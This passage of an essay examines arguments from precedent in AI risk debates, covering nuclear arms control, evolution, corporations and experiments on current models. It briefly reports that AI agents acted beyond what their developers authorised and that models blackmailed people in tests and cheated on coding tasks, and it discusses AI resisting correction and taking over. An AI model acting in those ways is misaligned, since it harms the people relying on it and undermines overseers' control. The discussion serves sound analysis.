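Defenders of the older precedents can also dispute the claim that past technologies weren't agents. An autopilot chooses the control movements that keep a plane on course. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated high-frequency trading seems to have played a part. Trading programs pursue profit and pick their own trades, so they meet the definition of an agent, if only a narrow one. Regulators responded to the crash with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

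If the trading programs were agents, then people have already governed agents with fairly simple rules. An objector could reply that no trading program understood what a circuit breaker was or tried to stop regulators from introducing one. This is a better objection than the one about tools, because it is specific about which part of agency matters. The narrowed relevance premise is that a technology that couldn't recognise and work against its controls is little evidence about whether we can control one that could.

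The premise is plausible outside the debate about AI, since nobody would judge a prison by how well it held furniture. It also no longer depends on full agency. Bacteria pursue no goals, but they evolve resistance to antibiotics, so the premise is a weaker objection to the biological precedents that Manheim and Byrnes disagreed about than to electricity.

Precedents in which people worked against the controls also survive this objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the early internet let fifteen-year-olds bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders responded by improving browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying people to report new ones, rather than by restricting access to computers. The worms and viruses weren't agents in any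 interesting sense, but the people who wrote them were, and defenders had to cope with opponents who adapted. This is a reasonable precedent for whether society can withstand people who misuse AI.

Computer security is a weaker precedent for an AI that misbehaves on its own initiative. Most security defences keep strangers out, but a company gives its AI agent the passwords and permissions it needs to do its work. Such an agent resembles a dishonest employee more than a hacker, and paying people to report browser flaws does little to stop dishonest employees.

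In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted beyond what their developers had authorised. AI does therefore differ from earlier tools, but whether the difference matters depends on the question being asked.

### Keeping a precedent for some questions

Agency may matter little to how quickly firms adopt AI. A hospital may have to get a regulator's approval, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes whether or not the new system chooses its own steps. An objector can still argue that agents would require less reorganization than past technologies did. Factory owners had to rearrange their plants around electric motors, but a new employee can step into an existing job. If firms could take on AI agents as they take on staff, the history of electrification would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

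Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection by pointing out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that companies are reluctant to let agents learn from costly mistakes, even in jobs such as customer service. But new employees also lack that knowledge and make such mistakes, and firms still hire them. So the two sides disagree about how much agents can learn on the job and at what cost, which people can study without settling whether AI is "normal".

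Some people accept the comparison with past technologies on one of these questions and reject it on another. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor by asking whether AI is normal. By their account, he agrees with them about jobs, since employment has held up so far, but not about safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers didn't foresee. They think he is wrong about safety but don't accuse him of inconsistency. They had already written in their newsletter that someone could coherently accept their economic case without accepting their case about safety, because the arguments hardly overlap.

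A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, criticises *AI as Normal Technology* for moving from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The post is right that this doesn't follow, since a system that resists correction could also spread slowly. But it also doesn't follow from AI being an agent that firms will adopt it quickly.

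Nuclear arms control allows the same separation in more detail, because people use it to answer so many questions about AI.

| Question about AI | What nuclear history offers | Does it matter that AI is an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Will rival states accept limits? | The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, but the superpowers later agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Little, unless governments come to fear the AI itself |
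| Can inspectors check that states comply? | Decades of monitoring weapons and the materials for them | Little, if inspectors track chips |
| Can states deter one another? | Mutual Assured Destruction | Somewhat, if an AI could survive an attack by copying itself |
| Can owners prevent unauthorised use? | Coded locks on weapons | A great deal, if the AI itself is the unauthorised user |
| Will the system resist correction? | Almost nothing, since no warhead has tried to avoid being dismantled | A great deal |

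Hatz reports a 2023 study by Baker of how states verified nuclear agreements. Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement might become no harder than the nuclear problems states have already solved, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods and institutions early. Chips take up the same space whether or not the program running on them chooses its own steps. An objector could say that a capable AI might help a government hide its chips, but the AI would then be acting as a skilled assistant, and nuclear inspectors have dealt with governments that had skilled people helping them cheat.

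The agency objection is easier to assess for the locks on nuclear weapons, where it undermines one lesson but not another. American engineers fitted the weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. Some researchers have suggested an equivalent for AI. Ding, in a 2024 study that Hatz also covers, uses the history of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to ask when rivals can share such technology. He finds that the more complex kinds need close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing its secrets. This lesson about governments still holds if AI is an agent. But the locks themselves give no reassurance about controlling an agent, because their designers had to guard against thieves and rogue officers, not against the weapon itself.

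Someone can therefore use nuclear history to think about inspection and refuse to use it to predict whether an AI will resist correction. These positions are consistent because a rule about resisting correction doesn't apply to inspecting chips.

Separating questions can become a way to keep only the convenient lessons. Someone who accepts nuclear history as evidence about inspection has to accept the discouraging parts too, including the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules. They should also have a reason for separating the questions before they look at the lessons. For example, someone could argue that inspectors look at hardware, and that agency doesn't change hardware, without knowing whether nuclear inspections had gone well or badly.

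Agency might make agreement on AI easier than nuclear history suggests. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think an agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some understanding of what a stable situation would look like. Two governments that each feared losing control of their own AI would share a problem that nuclear weapons never quite gave them. It is hard to say how strongly this would motivate them to agree, since a government may fear its rival more.

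The Institute for Law & AI's catalogue lists "agent" among the terms for how AI works, and "nuclear weapons" and "electricity" among the terms for how people use it. A person can accept all three descriptions and still reject a particular inference from each.

### Other differences from nuclear weapons

In her 2025 review, Hatz does not list agency among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology, probably because the works she reviews are mostly about how governments and companies behave.

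Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports that mention AI alongside terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", and found more through their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or strategy. She left out works that made no recommendations or that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. These criteria suit a review that collects lessons, but few works arguing that there are no lessons to collect would meet them. So the 43 works can't be used to estimate what share of researchers find the comparison useful.

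She sorts them by subject into the early history of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. She finds that the comparison supplies concepts and warnings, and also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy, and an American government report proposed that an international body take over the dangerous work. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that report's idea for AI. They can cite the report to show that serious people once considered such a plan, regardless of how similar nuclear weapons and language models are.

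Hatz lists, among other differences, that AI is software while nuclear weapons need physical materials, and that private companies lead AI development while states controlled the early nuclear programmes. Used as objections without further argument, each of these rules out a different set of precedents from the same literature. The table adds agency for comparison.

| Precedent for governing AI | "Wasn't an agent" | "Was physical, not software" | "Came from states, not private firms" |
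|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Nuclear power safety | Ruled out | Ruled out | Survives where private firms run the plants |
| Aviation safety | Ruled out, except perhaps for autopilots | Ruled out | Survives |
| Drug licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Survives |
| Financial regulation | Survives for banks, but not for most of their products | Survives | Survives |
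| Controls on encryption | Ruled out | Survives | Survives |

A critic who rejects an "IAEA for AI" because software isn't uranium can't consistently suggest copying the aviation authorities, because aeroplanes aren't software either. Kapoor and Narayanan avoid this inconsistency in their 2026 essay by naming a mechanism. They say that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Their main precedent is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. Encryption had no physical bottleneck either, so their objection to the nuclear precedent doesn't apply to it.

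Supporters of chip controls would dispute that the premise applies to AI, since advanced chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so controls would gain only that much time. The disagreement is now about how long a chip shortage can delay a determined rival, which is a much better question than whether AI resembles uranium.

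The objection about private firms rules out fewer precedents than it seems to. It counts against the Manhattan Project as a guide to how companies will behave, but not against aircraft or drugs, which private companies have long made under close supervision. It doesn't rule out every nuclear precedent either. Some researchers draw on the liability rules for nuclear power, which typically make a plant's operator responsible for accidents, limit how much it must pay and require insurance or a government guarantee. Where private companies run the plants, those rules already apply to them.

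A difference can also make an argument from precedent stronger. Ord used the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to argue that a leading AI project couldn't keep its key ideas from rivals for long. Someone might object that the Manhattan Project was a wartime military programme, while today's leading AI developers are companies. But companies usually have weaker security than Los Alamos had, and their researchers can leave to work for a competitor. If secrets got out of Los Alamos, Ord has even more reason to expect them to get out of a company.

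## The answer that AI has no precedent

When B points out that A's objection to language models as a precedent also rules out human evolution, A can reply, "Then I give up evolution too. Nothing as capable as this AI has ever existed, so we can't infer what it will want from any earlier case."

This reply is consistent, because A no longer relies on anything that the objection rules out. B can't restore the contradiction by naming other precedents, because A rejects those too. The test works only on someone who accepts at least one precedent.

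B can still point out that the reply also rules out precedents A might want to use. If A fears AI, A can no longer cite evolution or anything else that went wrong in the past. An optimist who gives the same reply can't cite the technologies that people learned to use safely. The lack of precedents favours neither of them, because it removes evidence on both sides. They can still use arguments that need no precedent, such as the argument that resources would help an AI with almost any goal. Even this one probably owes some of its appeal to what we have seen people and companies do.

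Some people who say that AI has no precedent mean something weaker than A's claim that no earlier case is any evidence about the AI's goals. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a LessWrong post, says that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more characteristics that matter for governing it. That is surely true, but a precedent only has to match AI in whatever determines the answer to the question at hand. Someone could agree with the post and still use many precedents, each for a different purpose.

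### Comparisons chosen for their image

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in a forum post that people should largely stop relying on analogies and give detailed arguments instead. He thought people who worry about AI choose comparisons for the image they evoke. For example, he asked why the researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared developing AI on a podcast to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and maul you when it grows up, rather than a golden retriever.

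Barnett accepted that one chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised creature *could* turn on the people who raised it. He objected to people also using it to suggest that AI is *likely* to do so, since a single case picked for its effect tells us little about likelihood. A reader defended Cotra's choice because many people assume that an AI will be good if we treat it well, and the chimpanzee reminds them that appearances can deceive. Barnett agreed that they can, but saw no strong reason to think that they do with AI.

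Barnett also thought that people examine the comparisons they dislike much more closely than the ones they like. Cotra had rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because nobody writes out an AI's behaviour in code. Barnett agreed with her, but asked whether the chimpanzee comparison would hold up under the same scrutiny.

Barnett thought that a comparison could still form part of a serious argument if it belonged to a *reference class*, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens. Whoever drew up the class would have to search for all the relevant cases, not just the convenient ones. To replace the chimpanzee, someone might list every kind of animal that people raise and count how many are dangerous as adults. The result would depend heavily on whether the list included animals that people have bred for tameness, so the two sides would first have to agree on whether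 training an AI is like breeding. A reader suggested that a reference class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial. By that standard, there may not be a good one for an AI's goals.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar complaint in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). He considers modern AI a fundamentally new kind of thing and distrusts articles that say it is just like something else. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers took over the name and the job, but replacing those people was a tiny part of their effect on work. Barak finds some truth in most popular comparisons for AI, but thinks each leaves out something important.

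| AI is like | What Barak accepts | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| A parrot that repeats patterns in language | Training does reward a model for predicting text | The largest GPT-3 model was only slightly better at prediction than a smaller one, but got 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions right, against 9.2 per cent |
| A blurry copy of the web | A model is much smaller than the web | ChatGPT already had 100 million users, who could have used the web itself |
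| Markets and bureaucracies | All of them process huge amounts of information | People also use AI as a tutor or a writing assistant |
| A new species | Some future AI will be like an individual creature | Most may not be, and intelligence is a mixture of skills, so a bigger "brain" needn't be better at everything |

Barak still accepts comparisons limited to one aspect of AI, or to one type of AI used in a certain way. He prefers to compare training neural networks with human learning, but he doesn't take even this comparison for granted. It suggests that models, like pupils, should learn much better from material in a carefully planned order, and he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of that. This is a good way to treat a comparison because it shows where the comparison might fail.

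### Comparisons that nobody announces

In his post, Barnett expected AIs to be "born directly into our society", to fill roles shaped for humans and to interact with us constantly. A reader noticed that this resembled a description of children, and said that constant contact sounds reassuring only because we are already thinking of children. If the passage had begun with an alien intelligence whose goals nobody understood, the same contact would have sounded alarming.

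Barnett replied that the passage was meant to be evocative and was separate from his argument, and he added a paragraph to make this clearer. That answers the charge that he contradicted himself, but the reader also thought that a comparison hidden in the wording is worse than an open one. If someone says "AI is like a child", I can ask which features of children they have in mind, but it is easy to miss the comparison in "born into our society".

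Barnett also called his picture "a straightforward extrapolation of current trends", and another reader objected that extrapolation involves a choice of comparison too. A forecaster has to choose which trend to extend and whether it will continue in a straight line, speed up or break. In 2024, models were becoming both more helpful and more capable, and the two trends suggest different futures. Extending either trend uses the recent past as the precedent.

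A third reader cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that nobody can think without analogy. If he is right, nobody could avoid comparisons entirely, though the reader noted that Barnett hadn't asked for that. Hofstadter's claim doesn't support any particular comparison, because it applies equally to the worst ones. People can also use a comparison to find an idea and then check the idea separately. A commenter gave the example of steering a rocket, which might lead someone to ask which assumptions of control engineering hold for AI, though it doesn't show that an AI will be hard to steer.

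Other comparisons amount to saying that AI has no precedent. One reader preferred to compare AI with aliens rather than with today's models, because we know nothing about aliens and so won't become overconfident. Barnett answered that the word "aliens" makes people think of Hollywood creatures that are bent on extermination and share no history or concepts with us. If the point is that we don't know what AI will do, it is better to say that directly.

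### Have experiments replaced precedents?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives a different reason for dropping broad comparisons, which is that we now have better evidence. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to guess that the next war will too, then adjust for whatever else we know. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war in Ukraine has had fewer than a million casualties, because almost any direct evidence about that war should count for much more.

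The post argues that comparing AI with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but that we can now observe how trained models behave in situations their training didn't cover. New evidence also weakened a comparison with animals. As late as 2015, the post's author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have easily observable goals, since intelligent animals do, but models then learned to hold intelligent conversations without showing much sign of goals.

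The post acknowledges in a footnote that its argument about wars is itself an analogy. This doesn't undermine the argument, because the post's advice is to prefer better evidence and the wars only illustrate it. But the illustration fits AI poorly if the question is whether the goals of a much more capable AI will match its training objective. Casualty reports from Ukraine are about the war in question, whereas experiments on today's models are not about that future AI. The experiments are more like detailed records of recent wars, which may be the best available guide to the next one.

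Anyone who uses today's models to predict how an AI more capable than anything before it will behave is also arguing from a precedent. If evolution can't be evidence about that AI because nothing so capable has existed, then no experiment run so far can be either. Someone who accepts the experiments but rejects evolution has to explain why the experiments remain informative despite the gap in capability.

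Both sides in the debate about AI risk make inferences of this kind. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says that many of its author's intuitions come from using Claude, Anthropic's model, which seemed to understand harmlessness and act on it even in tricky ethical dilemmas. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that sort of reasoning in general terms, arguing that developers have to get an AI's goals right before it is able to kill them, and that the result has to hold in conditions they could never thoroughly test, however "empirical" their work on weaker systems feels.

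Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers train them to sound friendly. But in their supplement, they also say their theory predicts the behaviour of models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that these faults are human, which is a problem for a theory that predicts alien motives. They also argue that if friendly behaviour counts for little because many goals could produce it, then by the same reasoning a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be plotting to poison everyone.

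The parallel with a colleague who brings cookies works against anyone who says that friendly behaviour is no evidence at all. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who can reply that nobody trained the colleague repeatedly until she brought cookies, and that we have long experience of people like her. The same reasoning lets them give more weight to bad behaviour than to good. We learn less from a shop assistant's smile than from an insult, because the job requires the smile.

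### What would justify the step from today's models

Biologists take a similar step whenever they infer from animals what will happen in people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's running example, aflatoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce on foods such as nuts and maize. They readily cause liver cancer in rats, but mice are much more resistant. Rats and mice are about equally similar to us overall, so we can't use overall similarity to decide which is the better guide. It is more useful to compare how rat, mouse and human livers process the poison.

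The philosopher of science Reiss (2017) likewise counts a difference as important if it is in a feature that causes the effect. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of inferring a drug's effects in people from its effects in animals, and concludes that an inference is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar in both.

Experiments on today's models are a closer precedent for future AI than evolution is if developers go on using gradient descent and large amounts of human text, because present and future models will then share much of the process that produces their goals. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* ranked experiments on language models as the best evidence, followed by learning during a human lifetime and then evolution. The commenter was therefore treating the experiments as one more precedent, and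 the best of the three.

Similar mechanisms aren't enough by themselves, though. In the mid-twentieth century, some biologists doubted that anyone could learn much about complex organisms from viruses that infect bacteria, but studying them led to discoveries about genes that also held for humans. But one reader, discussing what this implies for AI, imagined aliens who had studied only bacteria and wanted to know about the intelligent creatures on Earth. They might conclude that we reproduce by splitting in two. The genetic findings carried over because DNA does much the same job in bacteria and humans, and the aliens couldn't have told which of their own findings would carry over.

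Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*. To know whether rats are like us in the respect that matters, we have to know something about how the poison affects us, and if we knew enough about that we wouldn't need the rats. Biologists can partly escape the circle by studying human tissue, but nobody can sample an AI that doesn't exist yet. Howick and Aronson add that our knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, may not apply outside the laboratory and sometimes misleads us because mechanisms can behave paradoxically. They still think such knowledge can reduce the problem, though nothing can solve it entirely.

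To justify relying on today's models, someone would therefore need to explain which part of training produces a model's goals and why greater capability wouldn't change how that part works. Researchers could test the second claim at the levels of capability they can reach. Suppose they trained a series of models in the same way, each far more capable than the last, and measured how often each kept to its intended goal in unfamiliar situations. If the rate hardly changed, that would be some evidence that capability doesn't affect whether a model's goals match the intended ones. If it fell steadily, the experiments A rejected would support A's objection.

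The series would stop short of the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, an AI that could succeed if it tried to kill us. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between that AI and the ones we can test safely. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, during which people can find and correct problems. This is a good answer if the danger grows gradually with capability. It is less convincing if an AI's behaviour depends on whether it expects to win, because the behaviour could then change at one step after many good ones.

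People can give present experiments partial weight when predicting future systems. In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt assigned rough weights to the things he uses to make such predictions. He gave 4 to the machine learning of the time, 3 to complex systems, 2 to thought experiments, 0.5 to evolution, 0.3 to humans and 0.1 to non-human animals. He thought it indefensible to weight current systems five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse.

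Steinhardt gave animals a low weight partly because he expected future systems to be more capable than humans. Like animals, the systems of 2022 were less capable than humans overall, yet he gave them the highest weight. This would be inconsistent if lower capability were enough to disqualify a precedent. But he used it only to reduce a weight, and current systems are relevant in a way that animals are not, because future systems will probably be developed from them. A commenter found it hard to give any weights without a more specific question, which is a fair criticism of the list.

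### Does the objector go on to use a precedent?

Someone who claims to have given up all precedents may go on using them without noticing. Phrases such as "people have always" or "most technologies" can be a sign of this when the person uses them later about the same question. Using a precedent for a different question is a contradiction only if the person said that AI has no precedent for anything.

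Barnett never went that far, but his later work shows why to check whether a critic of analogies goes on to use one. By 2025 he was writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and analogies, then proposes human learning as a "more accurate analogy" than evolution. It argues that someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. Barnett and his co-authors give much the same reason as Pope for preferring this comparison, but they chose a convenient example. They could instead have chosen a child who grows up in a devout family and loses their faith, just as Cotra could have chosen a golden retriever.

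The same essay considers a comparison in which people enslave young dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it wouldn't much matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would roast their owners either way. Barnett and his co-authors answer that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would help. But shortly before this, they base an argument on people made far more intelligent by many generations of genetic engineering, who don't exist either. As worded, their objection rules out their own example. They could narrow it by saying that we know a lot about humans and genes and nothing about dragons.

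*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues almost entirely from history that nobody can prevent AI from automating virtually all jobs, because societies develop whatever technologies become possible and useful. It cites the two men who independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, the similar cities and institutions of the Aztecs and the Spanish, and the failure of governments to contain the printing press and encryption.

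This comes closer to the reference class Barnett asked for in 2024, because it includes many cases and discusses some that point the other way. It sets aside nuclear power because it has substitutes, and human cloning because its advantages would take decades or longer to appear. It counts nuclear weapons as a failure of control because many countries built them, but a fuller list would also count the countries that could have built them and didn't.

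They also predict that full automation will bring an age of invention "so profound that it has no precedent". That is consistent with using history to argue that automation will come, since whether it will come and what it will bring are different questions. But they also say that the benefits will probably far exceed the costs, and if the age has no precedent, they can't support that claim by pointing out that earlier technologies made people better off.

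## Where the test itself goes wrong

Like any argument, the test can fail. The tester may refute a premise the objector never held, or treat a single exception as refuting a claim about what usually happens. The objector may believe the consequence that the tester calls absurd. The test also compares two uses of the same objection, so the objector can reply that the two uses differ.

### Guessing the premise

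The tester usually has to supply the objector's relevance premise, and is tempted to supply a broad one because broad premises are easier to refute than narrow ones. People who test arguments for AI risk face the same temptation. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and his institute of using a counting argument, a kind that creationists use against evolution. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any would work, and conclude that nature could never have found one. Gyges answers that evolution doesn't draw proteins at random. It modifies proteins that already work, and these often resemble one another. The ones we use for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent alike. Gyges thinks the case for doom has the same form as the creationist argument, reasoning that hardly any of the vast number of possible minds would treat us well, and so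 the one we build won't.

If that is the premise, it fails. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that selecting minds for their results tends to leave them with other goals, and their precedent for this is natural selection, which is not a random draw. Gyges responds in the best way a tester can, by quoting the other side. One quotation describes an AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Such passages are good evidence that some pessimists have relied on counting, but they don't show that the pessimists have no other argument. Gyges has therefore refuted one argument for doom, but not the one from evolution.

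A reader of Slate Star Codex disliked the whole tactic for a related reason. He felt it embarrassed people for not making their arguments airtight, and an honest answer often depends on a subtle distinction that an audience will take for an excuse. Checking the premise with objectors first avoids this, but according to Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, people are often too vague to have decided exactly what they are arguing, and an opponent's version may influence what they come to think they meant. A tester can reduce this risk by offering several versions, from broad to narrow, and letting the objector choose.

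### One exception to a tendency

The daughter who defended her criminal boyfriend by citing Martin Luther King refuted only the claim that every criminal is a bad influence. Another reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that the father may have meant that criminals are more likely than other people to be bad influences, which would make the boyfriend's record some evidence against him. Suppose 10 per cent of young men are bad influences, but 40 per cent of those with a criminal record are. King would be among the other 60 per cent, so his example doesn't contradict this weaker claim.

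Juthe makes the same point about a diagnosis. Jane has red spots and a fever, so she probably has measles. One patient with spots and a fever but no measles doesn't refute this inference, because it was only meant to be probable.

The daughter could still attack the tendency. If the boyfriend's offence was taking part in a peaceful protest, the 40 per cent is the wrong figure for him. A parallel argument can also show that a reason is too weak to support even a "probably". In Juthe's example, someone argues that there are probably no moral principles, because rational people can't agree on what they are. A critic replies that people can also disagree about the exact height of a mountain, which is no reason to think that mountains have no height. A defender of the argument then has to explain why disagreement counts for more in ethics, perhaps by pointing out that we can measure mountains.

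Suppose A retreats from "language models tell us nothing" to "systems no more capable than humans are usually poor guides to systems that are". B can't refute this with one example of a good guide, because "usually" allows exceptions. But B can ask how A knows, since nobody has yet had an AI more capable than people at nearly everything to check the guides against. B can also argue that A should trust evolution less for the same reason.

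### A consequence the objector accepts

In another example from Juthe, someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. A critic replies that driving without a seat belt should then be legal, because it is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. The reply works only against people who support seat-belt laws, since a libertarian would agree with both arguments.

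The researcher Katja Grace ran into this problem in 2022, when she objected in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that the argument for AI risk proves too much. Her version of the argument has three steps. Advanced AIs will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful. Their goals will probably conflict badly with ours, because acceptable goals are hard to find and harder to instil. AIs more capable than us will then take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating power and resources.

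Grace replaced "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them goals that match humanity's. A firm that pursues only revenue might do well for a while and then use its influence in ways that blatantly harm society. Corporations can also do far more than any individual can. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to take the future out of our hands. Grace thinks these are real problems with corporations, but that people don't generally consider them a threat to human existence.

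Some people might accept the conclusion that the test treats as absurd. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* expected the people most frightened of AI to reply that corporations scare them almost as much. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another reply on the Forum, argues that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and we should expect the most powerful organisations to pose the largest risks. Governments control the nuclear arsenals, so it is hardly absurd to think that a human organisation could destroy civilisation.

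Grace's best reply to people who accept the parallel is to ask how much of it they accept. The argument's conclusion is that the future will very likely be bad if most AIs have bad goals. Anyone who accepts the parallel must also believe that corporations or governments will very likely ruin the future, which is a much stronger claim than that they are dangerous. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army, but the British government eventually took its territories away. Someone who thinks governments will usually be able to rein in companies like this does not accept the parallel.

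### Answering with a difference

Most defenders of the argument would rather say that corporations are different. Grace anticipated three versions of this reply: corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in; they aren't smart enough; and they aren't coherent enough. She answers that the original argument should then include these differences, so that it applies to AIs and not to corporations. That is a fair demand, and some of the replies meet it better than others.

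The reply about humans is the strongest because it includes a mechanism. A corporation can do very little unless its staff cooperate, and they can refuse, resign or go to the police. The premise is that an organisation which depends on people's cooperation is little evidence about a system that doesn't. This also rules out governments as precedents, but it doesn't rule out humans' triumph over other species through intelligence, the precedent Grace finds at the start of many introductions to AI risk, because humans didn't need the other species' consent. The reply does create a problem for pessimists, since an AI that needs people to run power stations and make chips is in much the same position as a corporation.

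The reply about intelligence depends on how capable a system must be to count as superhuman. Grace uses the term for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", and a large corporation meets that description on many tasks. Pessimists can exclude corporations by requiring systems to be more capable than whole organisations, but then their argument doesn't cover the AIs that come before such systems.

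Incoherence is the weakest of the three. A firm's departments often work against each other, but so do people, and humanity has never agreed on its goals. This didn't stop humans from dominating other species. If incoherence disqualifies corporations as a precedent, it disqualifies humanity too.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slight change to the argument removes them. If a slight change is enough to answer her objection about corporations, Grace was right that the argument needed changing.

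### Where the comparisons stop

A commenter on Slate Star Codex noticed that a charge of proving too much always relies on an analogy. If the analogy is bad, someone can use an equally bad one to show that the charge itself proves too much. In one of his examples, someone claims that slavery is wrong because masters beat slaves, and a critic replies that marriage must then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. The commenter answers that treating people as objects is the point of slavery but an abuse of marriage. He says the critic's reasoning could equally excuse a feudal lord who claimed the right to sleep with his subjects' brides, since rich men can also exploit poor women under private property. The Marxist accepted this parallel, and by then the argument had moved far from slavery.

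Another commenter avoided this problem by saying what made slavery wrong. Masters could beat slaves, and the slaves could not leave. Anyone who thinks every arrangement of this kind is wrong can apply that rule directly to marriage, without deciding whether marriage is like slavery. The rule condemns a marriage that the law forbids a battered wife to end, but not one she is free to leave.

The same thing happens once A states the relevance premise about ability. The premise covers humans, so it deductively implies that human evolution is no evidence about an AI's goals, just as "all mammals are warm-blooded" implies that whales are. A can't reply that evolution is different, because the premise covers evolution regardless of any other differences.

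Juthe recommends asking opponents for their principle when they are likely to answer every comparison with "that's different". In 2006 a Swedish newspaper criticised a plan to let the government monitor more of what people do online, and asked its readers why they lock the toilet door. Supporters of the plan could say that you can't compare a toilet with the internet. But if they believe that people with nothing to hide should have nothing against surveillance, the toilet is a counterexample, and they have to restate their belief and say which features matter. Juthe warns that this is fair only if they were relying on such a principle, since otherwise the critic has set up a straw man.

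Philosophers disagree about whether every comparison has a general principle behind it. Bruce Waller thinks that when people's intuitions conflict, they need a principle to judge whether a difference is trivial or fatal to the comparison. Juthe replies that they can compare the relevant parts of the two cases directly, and that any principle they stated might be as controversial as the conclusion. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, also resists reading analogies as deductions with a missing premise, and Alhambra (2023), in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, argues that they work on particular cases without a universal principle.

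If these critics are right, someone can reasonably reject a precedent without being able to state a rule, and the tester can offer only a comparison in reply. But that person has only a judgement about one case, which gives anyone who judges it differently little reason to change their mind.

### What makes a parallel faithful

In *By Parity of Reasoning*, Woods and Hudak (1989) describe this sort of comparison as an argument that two other arguments are either both good or both bad. The comparison settles a dispute only if both sides agree that the two arguments share whatever makes them good or bad, and agree on whether the second one is good. A difference between the two matters only if someone shows that it affects whether the argument works.

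Woods and Hudak apply this to an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect him. Thomson thinks you may disconnect him, and that a woman who is pregnant through rape may likewise have an abortion, even if the fetus has a right to life. Woods and Hudak list what makes it acceptable to disconnect the violinist, including the uncertain length of the arrangement, the loss of movement and privacy, and the threat to your income. They think pregnancy generally lacks these features, so they reject the parallel. Many readers would disagree, especially about privacy and income, but they can now argue about each feature separately.

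Juthe thinks two arguments can be parallel without having the same logical form, as long as each part that matters in one has a counterpart in the other. The strength of the refutation is then limited by how clearly the arguments are parallel, how clearly the parallel argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false.

In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody dated April Fools' Day, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) give seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human. The conclusion is obviously false, and they admit in a footnote that lamp posts seem to exceed us "in narrow dimensions". They don't name their targets, but readers will recognise common arguments that no machine will ever be more intelligent than a human.

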